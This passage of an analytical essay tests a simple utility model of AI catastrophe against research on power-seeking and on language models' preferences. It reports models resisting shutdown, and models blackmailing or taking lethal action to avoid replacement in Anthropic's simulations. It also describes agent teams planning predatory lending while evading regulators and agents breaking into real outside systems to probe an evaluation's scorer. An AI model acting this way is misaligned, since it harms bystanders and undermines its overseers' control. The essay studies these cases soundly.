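The problem mostly disappears if a machine could gain absolute power. It could then guarantee or rule out any port, so neither machine in the table could do better. The value of a position changes gradually as its lotteries change, so nearly absolute power is nearly as attractive. Tarsney concludes that such power would tempt most expected-utility maximisers, unless they would lose a lot by seeking it or can already expect something very good without it.

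Suppose a machine rates its favourite outcome 1 and a failed bid for absolute power 0. If it rates its prospects without a bid at 0.2, it will make a bid when its chance of success is above 20 percent. If it rates those prospects at 0.9, perhaps because it has made a good deal with people or is easy to satisfy, its chance of success must be above 90 percent.

The prediction is weaker in a world with many powerful agents, such as ours, where even the most powerful people can't control everything. If a successful bid would get the first machine only an outcome worth 0.25, it needs more than an 80 percent chance of success for the bid to be worthwhile. Seeking power can also rule out things an agent wants, such as a quiet private life. Tarsney thinks that in such a world, we may learn relatively little about what machines will do from the usefulness of power.

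Tarsney's theorems therefore support the catastrophe argument most strongly for the machine Yudkowsky and Soares have in mind, one so far ahead that nobody can stop it. They don't show that anyone will build such a machine. Tarsney says even a 50 percent chance that the first superintelligent agent would seek power is more than enough to worry about. But his theorems don't establish that probability for cases where seeking power is risky or takes a lot of resources, and he says it would be most interesting to calculate it for them.

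A machine could also have an intrinsic dislike of seeking power. If that dislike can be arbitrarily strong, no choice is certain, and absolute convergence fails. Tarsney suggests the weaker results might still hold, because someone who knows nothing about a machine has no reason to think it more likely to dislike seeking power than to like it. Designers who train a machine to avoid seeking power do have such a reason, if they can be confident the training worked. He leaves open how hard that will be.

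### Is the danger in the plan or in the planner?

In *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin*, Rob Bensinger (2023) tries to avoid the question of what machines want by locating the danger in plans themselves. He imagines drawing a plan at random, with the odds weighted by length, from every plan anyone could write down that would achieve some extremely ambitious goal, such as a fast computer simulation of a whole human brain. He claims that carrying out the plan would very probably kill everyone.

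Bensinger gives three reasons why he thinks the danger is "in the task itself" and not in some murky feature of agents. A task this hard usually requires knowledge and technology that could do a lot of other damage. A plan is more likely to succeed if it also gathers resources and removes threats. And people are both a resource and a threat, since a machine could use their bodies and food supplies, and they might build a rival machine. He allows that some successful plans are safe, but thinks the vast majority are not.

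Alex Turner, who led the work on the POWER theorems, objects on his website, TurnTrout, that Bensinger's claim is different from instrumental convergence. Instrumental convergence is about what most *goals* give a machine reason to do, while Bensinger's claim is about what most *successful plans* involve, which Turner calls "success-conditioned convergence". Turner argues that both claims depend on the AI's psychology, by which he means anything that affects how it chooses its actions.

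If 999 out of every 1,000 successful plans are lethal, a machine that picks one at random will almost certainly pick a lethal one. But a machine that checks each plan and rejects the lethal ones will keep looking until it finds a safe one. The two machines choose from the same plans and differ only in how they choose. Bensinger's random draw, weighted by length, is also a method of choosing.

Turner agrees that the world limits which plans can work. The world also determines the "alignment tax", which he defines as the chance of success a machine gives up by sticking to safe plans. If the best lethal plan would work 95 percent of the time and the best safe plan 80 percent, the tax is 15 percentage points. A machine that cares only about success picks the lethal plan, but one that values success at 1 and counts killing everyone as a loss of more than 0.15 picks the safe plan. The danger is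 entirely in the task only when no safe plan can succeed, as when someone asks for a way to torture everyone forever.

Bensinger makes a separate claim about psychology. He expects current methods to produce machines whose way of choosing plans is closer to a random draw than to that of a civilisation of brilliant humans. Readers of his post disputed this, including the researcher Quintin Pope, who replied that the standard training method does not pick at random from all the networks that perform well. Pope also argued that humans came out of a search process too, and their plans don't look randomly drawn.

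A defender suggested a more careful version of Bensinger's claim, in which human plans have special features that come from our biology and culture. Artificial networks will lack these features, so their plans will differ from ours far more than any two people's plans differ. Critics answered that networks trained on human writing learn at least some human habits of thought. Another reader didn't see why even a plan drawn at random would probably be lethal, if all we know about it is that it succeeds.

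Turner does not rule out a weaker claim, that strong training for success will by default produce machines that choose dangerous plans, partly because so many plans are dangerous. *Without fundamental advances, misalignment and catastrophe are the default outcomes* (2024) tries to support a similar claim. It considers machines that can do new science on the scale of curing cancer. Nobody can list the steps in advance, so people have to specify the task by its outcome, and the machine has to find its own way round unexpected obstacles. The report infers that such a machine will be able to choose actions for the sake of a future result, roughly as the simple model describes. It also argues that many different goals are compatible with the behaviour a machine is trained to produce.

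This is a better argument than the random draw because it explains why a useful machine would plan well, but it doesn't show which plans the machine would reject. The report mentions limits that don't depend on outcomes, such as always acting kindly or never killing. A cancer researcher can get past many obstacles without considering experiments on unwilling patients. Turner asks whether training will produce a machine that rejects such plans in the same way, and we can't answer that by studying the plans.

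### What the model needs before it predicts an outcome

Predicting what will happen requires adding at least five things to the simple model: the machine's actual goals, its abilities, its rivals, the downsides of seeking power, and each side's starting position.

A machine's goals depend largely on how hard it is to train machines to want what their makers intend. Yudkowsky and Soares compare this task to building space probes, nuclear reactors and secure computers, where small errors can be fatal. Kraus replies that such comparisons can mislead, and that AI systems may be able to help with the research.

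Intelligence doesn't translate directly into abilities. A reader of Bensinger's post observed that if a centrifuge needs an hour to run, no amount of intelligence will make it finish sooner. Yudkowsky and Soares expect a superintelligence to avoid many such delays by using simulations and better tools. Kraus accepts that these could speed up research a great deal, but doubts they would make it easy to invent something like self-copying microscopic factories.

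Kraus points out that there could be billions of highly competent AI agents by the time a superintelligence exists, and some of them might help stop it. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that people won't know how to steer those agents either, so the agents might cooperate with each other and exclude people.

The starting position depends on what people do beforehand. In the book's main story, a machine called Sable steals a copy of itself, gets access to biological laboratories and starts a pandemic. Kraus notes that better security at AI companies and laboratories would make these steps harder. He also finds it implausible that the company would do no real safety testing and that nobody would suspect an AI.

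These additions can change the result completely even if nobody's desires change. Suppose again that people need 60 of 100 units of energy to live, and that the machine wants every unit it can get. If they fight, the winner takes everything. Fighting does people harm equivalent to losing 15 units, while the machine's chance of winning and the harm it suffers vary.

| What one adds to the model | What the machine does | Outcome |
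|---|---|---|
| It would win 5% of the time, and fighting would cost it 10 units | It expects to lose 5 units by fighting, so it does its work and takes what people give it | No visible conflict |
| It would win 40% of the time, and fighting would cost it 10 units | It expects 30 units from a fight, so it accepts a deal that gives it 35 and leaves people 65 | Coexistence |
| It would win 99% of the time at a cost of 1 unit, and people's work brings in another 80 units | It takes control of all the energy but gives people the 60 units they need to keep working | Disempowerment |
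| As above, but robots can do people's work for 20 units | It takes control of all the energy and replaces people | Extinction |

The desires conflict in the same way in all four rows. Even the second row could end in war if the machine badly overestimated its chances.

The first row makes the model hard to test, because a machine that is merely weak behaves just like one that is content. The model does predict that a machine will not turn down an increase in power that has no downside and would help it whatever it wanted. But few real choices have no downside, and a refusal could mean that the machine saw a hidden one rather than that the model was wrong.

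Supporters answer the demand for details with Soares's argument, cited by Bensinger, that many different paths lead to disaster. If so, finding a flaw in one story gives little reassurance. With five independent paths, each with a 30 percent chance, the chance of at least one happening would be about 83 percent. The chain of six claims, by contrast, fails if any one of them is false.

The two kinds of reasoning can be combined. A machine might take over by stealing money, spreading a disease or persuading people to obey it, and blocking one path would leave the others. But every path requires a machine that wants something incompatible with human survival or control and is capable enough to get it. If the chance of building such a machine were 20 percent, adding more paths could not raise the chance of disaster above 20 percent.

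## How well today's AI systems fit the model

The best-known AI systems of 2025 and 2026 are large language models. Developers train them on an enormous amount of writing to predict text, then train them further to follow instructions and solve problems. Nobody writes a utility function into them. If a language model ranks states of the world at all, the ranking comes from its training, and researchers have to infer it from the model's outputs and actions.

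Early writers on AI risk did not have today's language models in mind. Salib and Goldstein (2025), in *Today's AIs Aren't Paperclip Maximizers. That Doesn't Mean They're Not Risky*, argue that these models became good at reasoning largely by imitating people, so their goals look vaguely human too. It is hard to imagine one endlessly pursuing a pointless task, such as counting the same paperclips. But developers have added a second phase of training, which rewards long chains of reasoning that reach the right answer in subjects like mathematics, where a program can check it. AlphaZero learned its strange but effective style of play in a similar way, and Salib and Goldstein warn that this kind of training could make models' goals less human.

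### Do language models rank states of the world?

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) put together 500 short descriptions of possible outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the legal right to own property. They showed 23 language models two outcomes at a time, and each model had to answer "A" or "B" to show which it preferred. They swapped the order of the options so that a habit of picking the first one would cancel out.

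They then fitted a utility function to each model's answers. Because a model may answer the same question differently on different occasions, each outcome x has an average utility μ(x) and a spread σ(x). The probability that the model picks x over y is:

P(x over y) = Φ((μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ(x)² + σ(y)²))

Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. If the average utilities of two outcomes differ by 1 and each has a standard deviation of 0.5, the model picks the better one about 92 percent of the time. When utilities like these predict a model's choices well, the choices nearly follow a single ranking of outcomes.

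Larger AI systems fit the model better. In the largest systems, fewer than 1 percent of the sampled triples of outcomes were ranked in a circle, with A preferred to B, B to C, and C to A. Larger systems also came closer to valuing a gamble at the average utility of its possible results, as an expected-utility maximiser does. In 20 small scenarios with two starting states and two end states, they tended to value each starting state according to where it was likely to lead. This pattern disappeared when the researchers replaced the realistic probabilities with unrealistic ones.

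Mazeika and colleagues found some troubling preferences. The function they fitted to GPT-4o implied that the model would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life, and that it valued its own well-being above that of a middle-class American. They calculated these rates from curves fitted to many separate choices, and the model may deny such preferences if asked directly.

Mazeika and colleagues scored each outcome by how much power it would give an AI and compared the scores with the models' utilities. Models of all sizes moderately favoured non-coercive power. Larger models tended to strongly oppose coercive power, though a few capable ones still favoured it. Larger models were also more opposed to futures in which their strongest preferences had reversed, much as Bostrom expected of machines with final goals. The researchers say this does not show that present models actively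 resist such changes.

### Small improvements and reversed choices

A utility function can fit a fixed list of choices without predicting new ones. In *Incoherent Values?*, Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) therefore tested whether the models' preferences stayed consistent when the outcomes changed slightly. They took 100 outcomes from the earlier study and made seven versions of each, ranging from least to most attractive. They compared every version with the same 30 other outcomes, 20 times each.

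A model passes the test for a given outcome and rival if its rate of choosing the outcome never falls from one version to the next, better one. For example, a model that picks the fourth version over the rival in 10 of the 20 trials should pick the fifth at least 10 times. Across 16 model set-ups, the average pass rate was 59.5 percent. The table gives some of the results with and without "reasoning", a mode in which the model works through a problem before answering.

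| Model | Pass rate without reasoning | Pass rate with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 80.1% |
| GLM-4.5 Hybrid | 79.5% | 70.7% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% | 58.6% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% |

The smaller GPT-5.4 Mini did better than the full GPT-5.4 in both modes, which counts against the claim that consistency grows with size. Reasoning helped all three GPT models but not GLM-4.5. Models that compared two versions directly picked the better one 97 percent of the time on average, so the failures do not seem to come from misjudging which version was better.

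Consistency also varied by subject. With reasoning on, models passed 89 percent of the tests about human life and other species, but only 39 percent of those about personal freedom. Ajayi and colleagues suggest that people disagree more about freedom and religion, and that models reproduce the contradictions in the text they learned from.

The test is strict, since one small dip anywhere in the seven versions counts as a failure. Most of the models' choices still followed a general trend, and a curve that moved in only one direction fitted them closely. The test can also be too lenient. A model whose choices didn't depend on the version would pass, because its rate of choosing the outcome would never fall. Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest score, but its rates changed very little from one version to the next.

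Small reversals in a machine's preferences matter less to the argument about catastrophe than large ones. A machine might be inconsistent about whether it prefers 1,000 paperclips or 1,001 and still consistently prefer a world full of paperclips to a world full of people. But small reversals make it hard to identify a model's desired state, because that depends on the exact order at the top of its ranking.

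### Do the preferences motivate anything?

In the simple model, a machine acts to get what it ranks highly. Mazeika and colleagues tested this by asking AI models open questions, such as which painting they would save from a museum fire. The largest AI models gave the answer with the highest fitted utility more than 60 percent of the time. However, the test recorded only what the AI models said they would do.

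Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested whether models work harder for outcomes they prefer. They first fitted utility functions to seven models, and these functions predicted 94 percent of new choices correctly. They then asked the models to write essays, summaries of grant proposals and reports on technical failures, and to translate from Chinese into English. The instructions presented each task as a competition and promised that, if the model's work won, a sponsor would fund some outcome, such as saving the lives of people from a particular country. The outcome came from either the top or bottom third of that model's ranking.

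A panel of three language models compared the two pieces of work without being told what the sponsor had promised. In further experiments, Zhou and Ackerman varied other parts of the instructions. The table shows how often the panel preferred the work produced under the first condition, excluding ties.

| First condition | Second condition | First condition wins |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome the model ranks high | Outcome the model ranks low | 51.2% |
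| Strong urging to do well | No urging | 76.8% |
| "You are a world-class" writer or translator | "You are a skilled" writer or translator | 61.2% |
| Harmful outcome | No outcome | 40.5% |

The result for the models' own preferences is indistinguishable from chance. A direct request to try harder improved their work, so the result can't be explained by the models already doing their best. They also took some account of the sponsor, since they did worse when winning would fund something harmful. However, Zhou and Ackerman chose harmful causes that developers had probably trained the models to avoid, so this effect may come from that training rather than from a general habit of weighing consequences.

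A chess robot that cared about winning would play at least as well for 100 wins as for one. These models' rankings predict their answers but do not seem to affect their effort. The models might still act on their preferences when choosing between actions. *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?* (2026) reports that preferences inferred from choices with uncertain results describe models' later actions much better than the models' stated preferences do. *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making* (2026) cites similar gaps between stated and revealed preferences, and research in which how consistent a model's values appeared depended strongly on how the researchers asked about them.

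### Wrong goals and random errors

If a machine has a stable but mistaken goal, it should fail in the same direction again and again. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, tested for this by giving models the same task many times and dividing their errors into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is how far the average result is from the right one, and variance is how much the results differ from one another. Suppose a machine should send a human 60 units of energy. If it always sends 50, its average squared error is 100, all of it due to bias. If it sends 50 half the time and 70 the other half, the average squared error is again 100, but all of it is due to variance. Hägele and colleagues call the share of the error due to variance "error-incoherence". It is 0 in the first case and 1 in the second.

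Researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family of models on science and general knowledge questions, programming problems and questions about AI safety. In each area, errors became more incoherent as the models reasoned for longer or took more actions. Claude Sonnet 4 gave a different response in nearly every trial when asked about being disconnected.

Questions that need longer reasoning are usually harder, which could explain the pattern. The researchers therefore compared shorter and longer attempts at the same question. The longer attempts were about as accurate, but their errors were more incoherent.

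Larger models made fewer errors overall. As models grew, their errors on easy questions became more consistent. Their errors on the hardest questions tended to become less consistent, though this trend was noisy. In a separate experiment, Hägele and colleagues trained models of different sizes to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical surface. Bias fell faster than variance as the models grew, which suggests that they learned what the objective was before they learned to pursue it reliably.

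Hägele and colleagues conclude that future failures may look more like industrial accidents than like the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. One reason they give is that small errors build up over a long series of actions unless something corrects them. Averaging several answers reduces incoherence. If bias² and variance are both 50, averaging ten answers cuts the variance to 5 and the incoherence from 50 percent to about 9 percent. But an agent in the real world often can't try again.

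The forum post *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* objects that the technical definition of incoherence is uninteresting and that the paper confuses it with the ordinary meaning of the word. To see why the difference matters, suppose a machine wants all the energy for itself but takes it only when it thinks nobody is watching, which happens in one run out of 100. It sends nothing in that run and the correct 60 units in the other 99. Its average is 59.4, so bias² is only 0.36 out of a total error of 36. By this measure its errors are 99 percent incoherent, although it pursues a single goal carefully.

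The choice of tasks also limits the conclusion. Hägele and colleagues believe that the objectives in their experiments matched what the designers intended, so there was little reason for models to learn a wrong goal. They worry that when an objective is badly specified, the resulting bias would come to dominate as models improve and other errors shrink. Russell's warning about neglected variables concerns this kind of objective.

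### When only harm leads to success

*Agentic Misalignment* (2025), a study by the AI company Anthropic, tested whether language models would act against a company that planned to replace them or whose plans conflicted with the goal it had assigned them. In the simulations, the models started with harmless business goals at fictional companies and had access to email and sensitive information.

Models from several developers resorted to blackmail, spying and, in the most extreme scenario, actions that would kill someone. According to LawAI, DeepSeek-R1 chose to kill a fictional man named Kyle in 94 percent of runs, while Claude Sonnet 3.7 always accepted being replaced. LawAI argues that the threat of replacement and the incentives it creates for a goal-seeking agent best explain this behaviour, whether or not the models have true intentions.

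Anthropic, quoted on the software developer Simon Willison's weblog, explains that the models preferred ethical ways to achieve their goals and turned to harmful ones when the researchers closed off the alternatives. A simple utility function would produce both behaviours. If success adds 1 point and harming someone subtracts 0.6, a model with an ethical option that is sure to succeed will take it and get 1 point. When the only alternative to harm is failure, the model chooses harm, because harmful success gives it 0.4 points and failure gives it 0. If harm subtracted more than 1 point, the model would accept failure.

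These scenarios were highly artificial. Anthropic's researchers acknowledged that they had forced the models to choose between failure and harm, and that real situations usually offer better options (Fortune, 2025). Aengus Lynch, who worked on the study, said he had gone through hundreds of prompts to get Claude to blackmail someone (quoted in thezvi, *Tales of Agentic Misalignment*). A search like this can show that a behaviour is possible, but gives almost no evidence of how common it is. However, Lynch was surprised that prompts he had developed for Claude also worked on every other frontier model he tried, which a quirk of Claude's training would not explain.

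The models may also have recognised that they were being tested. Anthropic found that they misbehaved more when they stated that the situation was real than when they stated that it was a test. This makes it less likely that they were playing along with the researchers. It also means that good behaviour in an obvious test is weak evidence of good behaviour elsewhere.

Anthropic later offered another hypothesis, described in the Jerusalem Post, that models learn from science fiction in which AIs rebel when someone tries to switch them off, and repeat the pattern under pressure. The company has since changed its training data and methods, adding material that explains the principles behind good behaviour. If models are copying these stories, their behaviour should depend on how closely the situation resembles them, whereas if they are pursuing a goal, it should depend on whether harm would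 help them achieve it. Both could be true of the same model. A machine that blackmails people because characters in novels do so is still dangerous, and its behaviour is harder to predict from its goals.

A follow-up, *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026), describes problems other than blackmail, including cases in which newer models sabotaged code, assisted fraud, mislabelled material and coached whistleblowers. These behaviours do not all seem to reflect the same kind of desire. A model that assists fraud may be doing what its user wants at other people's expense, while one that coaches a whistleblower may be acting against its user to help others. Korinek and Balwit's distinction between direct and social alignment fits these cases better than a single conflict between a machine and humanity.

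### Resisting shutdown

Omohundro predicted that his chess robot would resist being switched off because it could not win games while unplugged. Palisade Research, which studies dangerous AI behaviour, found that language models sometimes interfered with their own shutdown in a computer environment it had built. The result could mean that models want to survive, or only that they want to finish their work.

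Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* examines why the company's Gemini 2.5 Pro model resisted shutdown. After analysing the model's reasoning, the researchers concluded that it was misguidedly trying to complete what it took to be its main goal. When they changed the instructions to say that accepting shutdown came first, the resistance vanished.

This fits a machine whose goal comes from its instructions. A shutdown would leave the task unfinished, so the model has a reason to interfere. Clearer instructions then work like the tampering penalty that designers could add to the chess robot's utility function.

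The investigation is evidence against a strong desire to survive for its own sake. It can't rule out a weak one, since clear instructions might outweigh such a desire. It also doesn't refute Omohundro, since in both his argument and the investigation, resistance to shutdown follows from having something left to do.

The remedy is encouraging because it was so simple, but whether it works depends on where the goal came from. People can rewrite a goal that they gave a model in its instructions. If a model acquired a goal during training and prioritized it over following instructions, a clearer prompt might not help. The remedy also raises the question of how much people should have to spell out. An employee who must finish a report, but leave when the fire alarm rings, knows without being told that she shouldn't disable the alarm.

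### Knowing what people want

Language models understand a great deal that people leave unsaid, and Thorstad regards this as an important difference from earlier systems. He describes an agent whose designers rewarded it for reducing the number of unwatered tomatoes it could see, so it learned to put a bucket over its head. By contrast, GPT-4o refused to give people tumours. When Thorstad also asked whether it would collect keys and leave the chests shut, it answered that this would defeat the purpose, since only open chests earned points.

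The simulations show that such understanding is not enough. Anthropic reports, in another passage that thezvi quotes, that all the models it tested showed they knew blackmail was unethical and did it anyway. They could say what people wanted but did not give it enough weight when it conflicted with their task.

Understanding can also get lost when several models work together. *AI Organizations Can Be More Effective but Less Aligned than Individual Agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared single models with teams on 12 tasks in which a business goal conflicted with an ethical one. Ten of the tasks were based on cases in which US agencies had taken action against real companies. In one task, a bank wanted to earn more from consumer loans, and the most profitable approach was to charge higher rates to people with poor credit.

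A single instance of Claude Opus 4.1 recognised this as predatory lending and proposed programmes to improve customers' finances instead. A team of agents running on the same model proposed to identify customers in poor areas and keep them borrowing with automatic refinancing, and planned how to avoid attention from regulators. On a scale from 0 to 1, the single instance scored 0.1 for business and 1.0 for ethics, while the team scored 0.8 for business and 0.35 for ethics.

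Nothing suggests that the agents in the team had worse desires. Shen and colleagues found that agents with narrow roles, such as searching the web or projecting revenue, concentrated on their own jobs and lost sight of the overall problem. Some also ignored emails from colleagues who raised ethical concerns, or left those colleagues out of later conversations. The borrowers in this example resemble Russell's neglected variables, because no agent was responsible for their interests.

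The gap between teams and single models varied by model. It was much smaller for Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic had specifically tested for safety as an agent. It was also smaller for models from other companies, but they followed Anthropic's ethical guidelines less closely to begin with. These results suggest that training can reduce the problem, but that tests of a single model may not predict how a group will behave.

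### Attacks on real systems in 2026

In 2025, Anthropic knew of no cases of agentic misalignment outside simulations. On 30 July 2026, it disclosed three incidents in which a Claude model had gained unauthorised access to another organisation's real computer systems. It found them by searching roughly 141,000 records of cyber evaluations (tests of a model's hacking skills) in which it believed Claude might have had internet access. In August it found a fourth incident, from January, involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6.

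A cyber evaluation tests whether a model can break into computers, so the model may end up attacking a real system in two ways. It may believe that the system is part of the test. Its probabilities P(W) are then wrong, and it might have stopped if it had known the system was real. Or it may realise that the system belongs to someone else and carry on because the break-in helps with the task, in which case its ranking D(W) gives too little weight to the owner's interests. Only the second case is evidence of conflicting desires. The first is closer to an industrial accident, and better isolation of the test would prevent it.

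During a cyber evaluation in July 2026, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. This case gives a better view of motive. METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, investigated and reported in August that the agents seemed mainly to want to learn how the evaluation's scorer worked, rather than to steal the answers.

An agent that wants a high score has an obvious reason to find out how the scorer works. It does not need a wider ambition, such as controlling Hugging Face, or a view about how the world should look after the test. The agents therefore resemble Omohundro's robot more than Bostrom's paperclip machine. Their goal was narrow, but they were unconstrained in the second sense, because nothing in that goal stopped them from attacking a company that had no part in the evaluation.

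The attack also fits poorly with the idea that AI failures are mostly random. Trying to learn about the scorer is a consistent response to an objective that rewards a high score. Hägele and colleagues had named badly specified objectives as the main exception to their prediction. The incident shows that a consistent and harmful goal can arise from an ordinary test, but a single case can't show which kind of failure is more common.

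An agent that cares only about its score on a test has nothing more to gain once the test ends. Grace's point about short horizons implies that this limit weakens as tasks get longer.

None of these incidents came close to the catastrophe in the simple model. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, October 2025) assessed the risk that the models Anthropic had deployed by summer 2025 would act on their own and contribute substantially to a later catastrophe, and judged it "very low, but not fully negligible". The attacks of 2026 do not contradict that estimate, which covered earlier models and a much worse kind of outcome. But they show that an agent can harm outsiders while pursuing a goal that has nothing to do with them.
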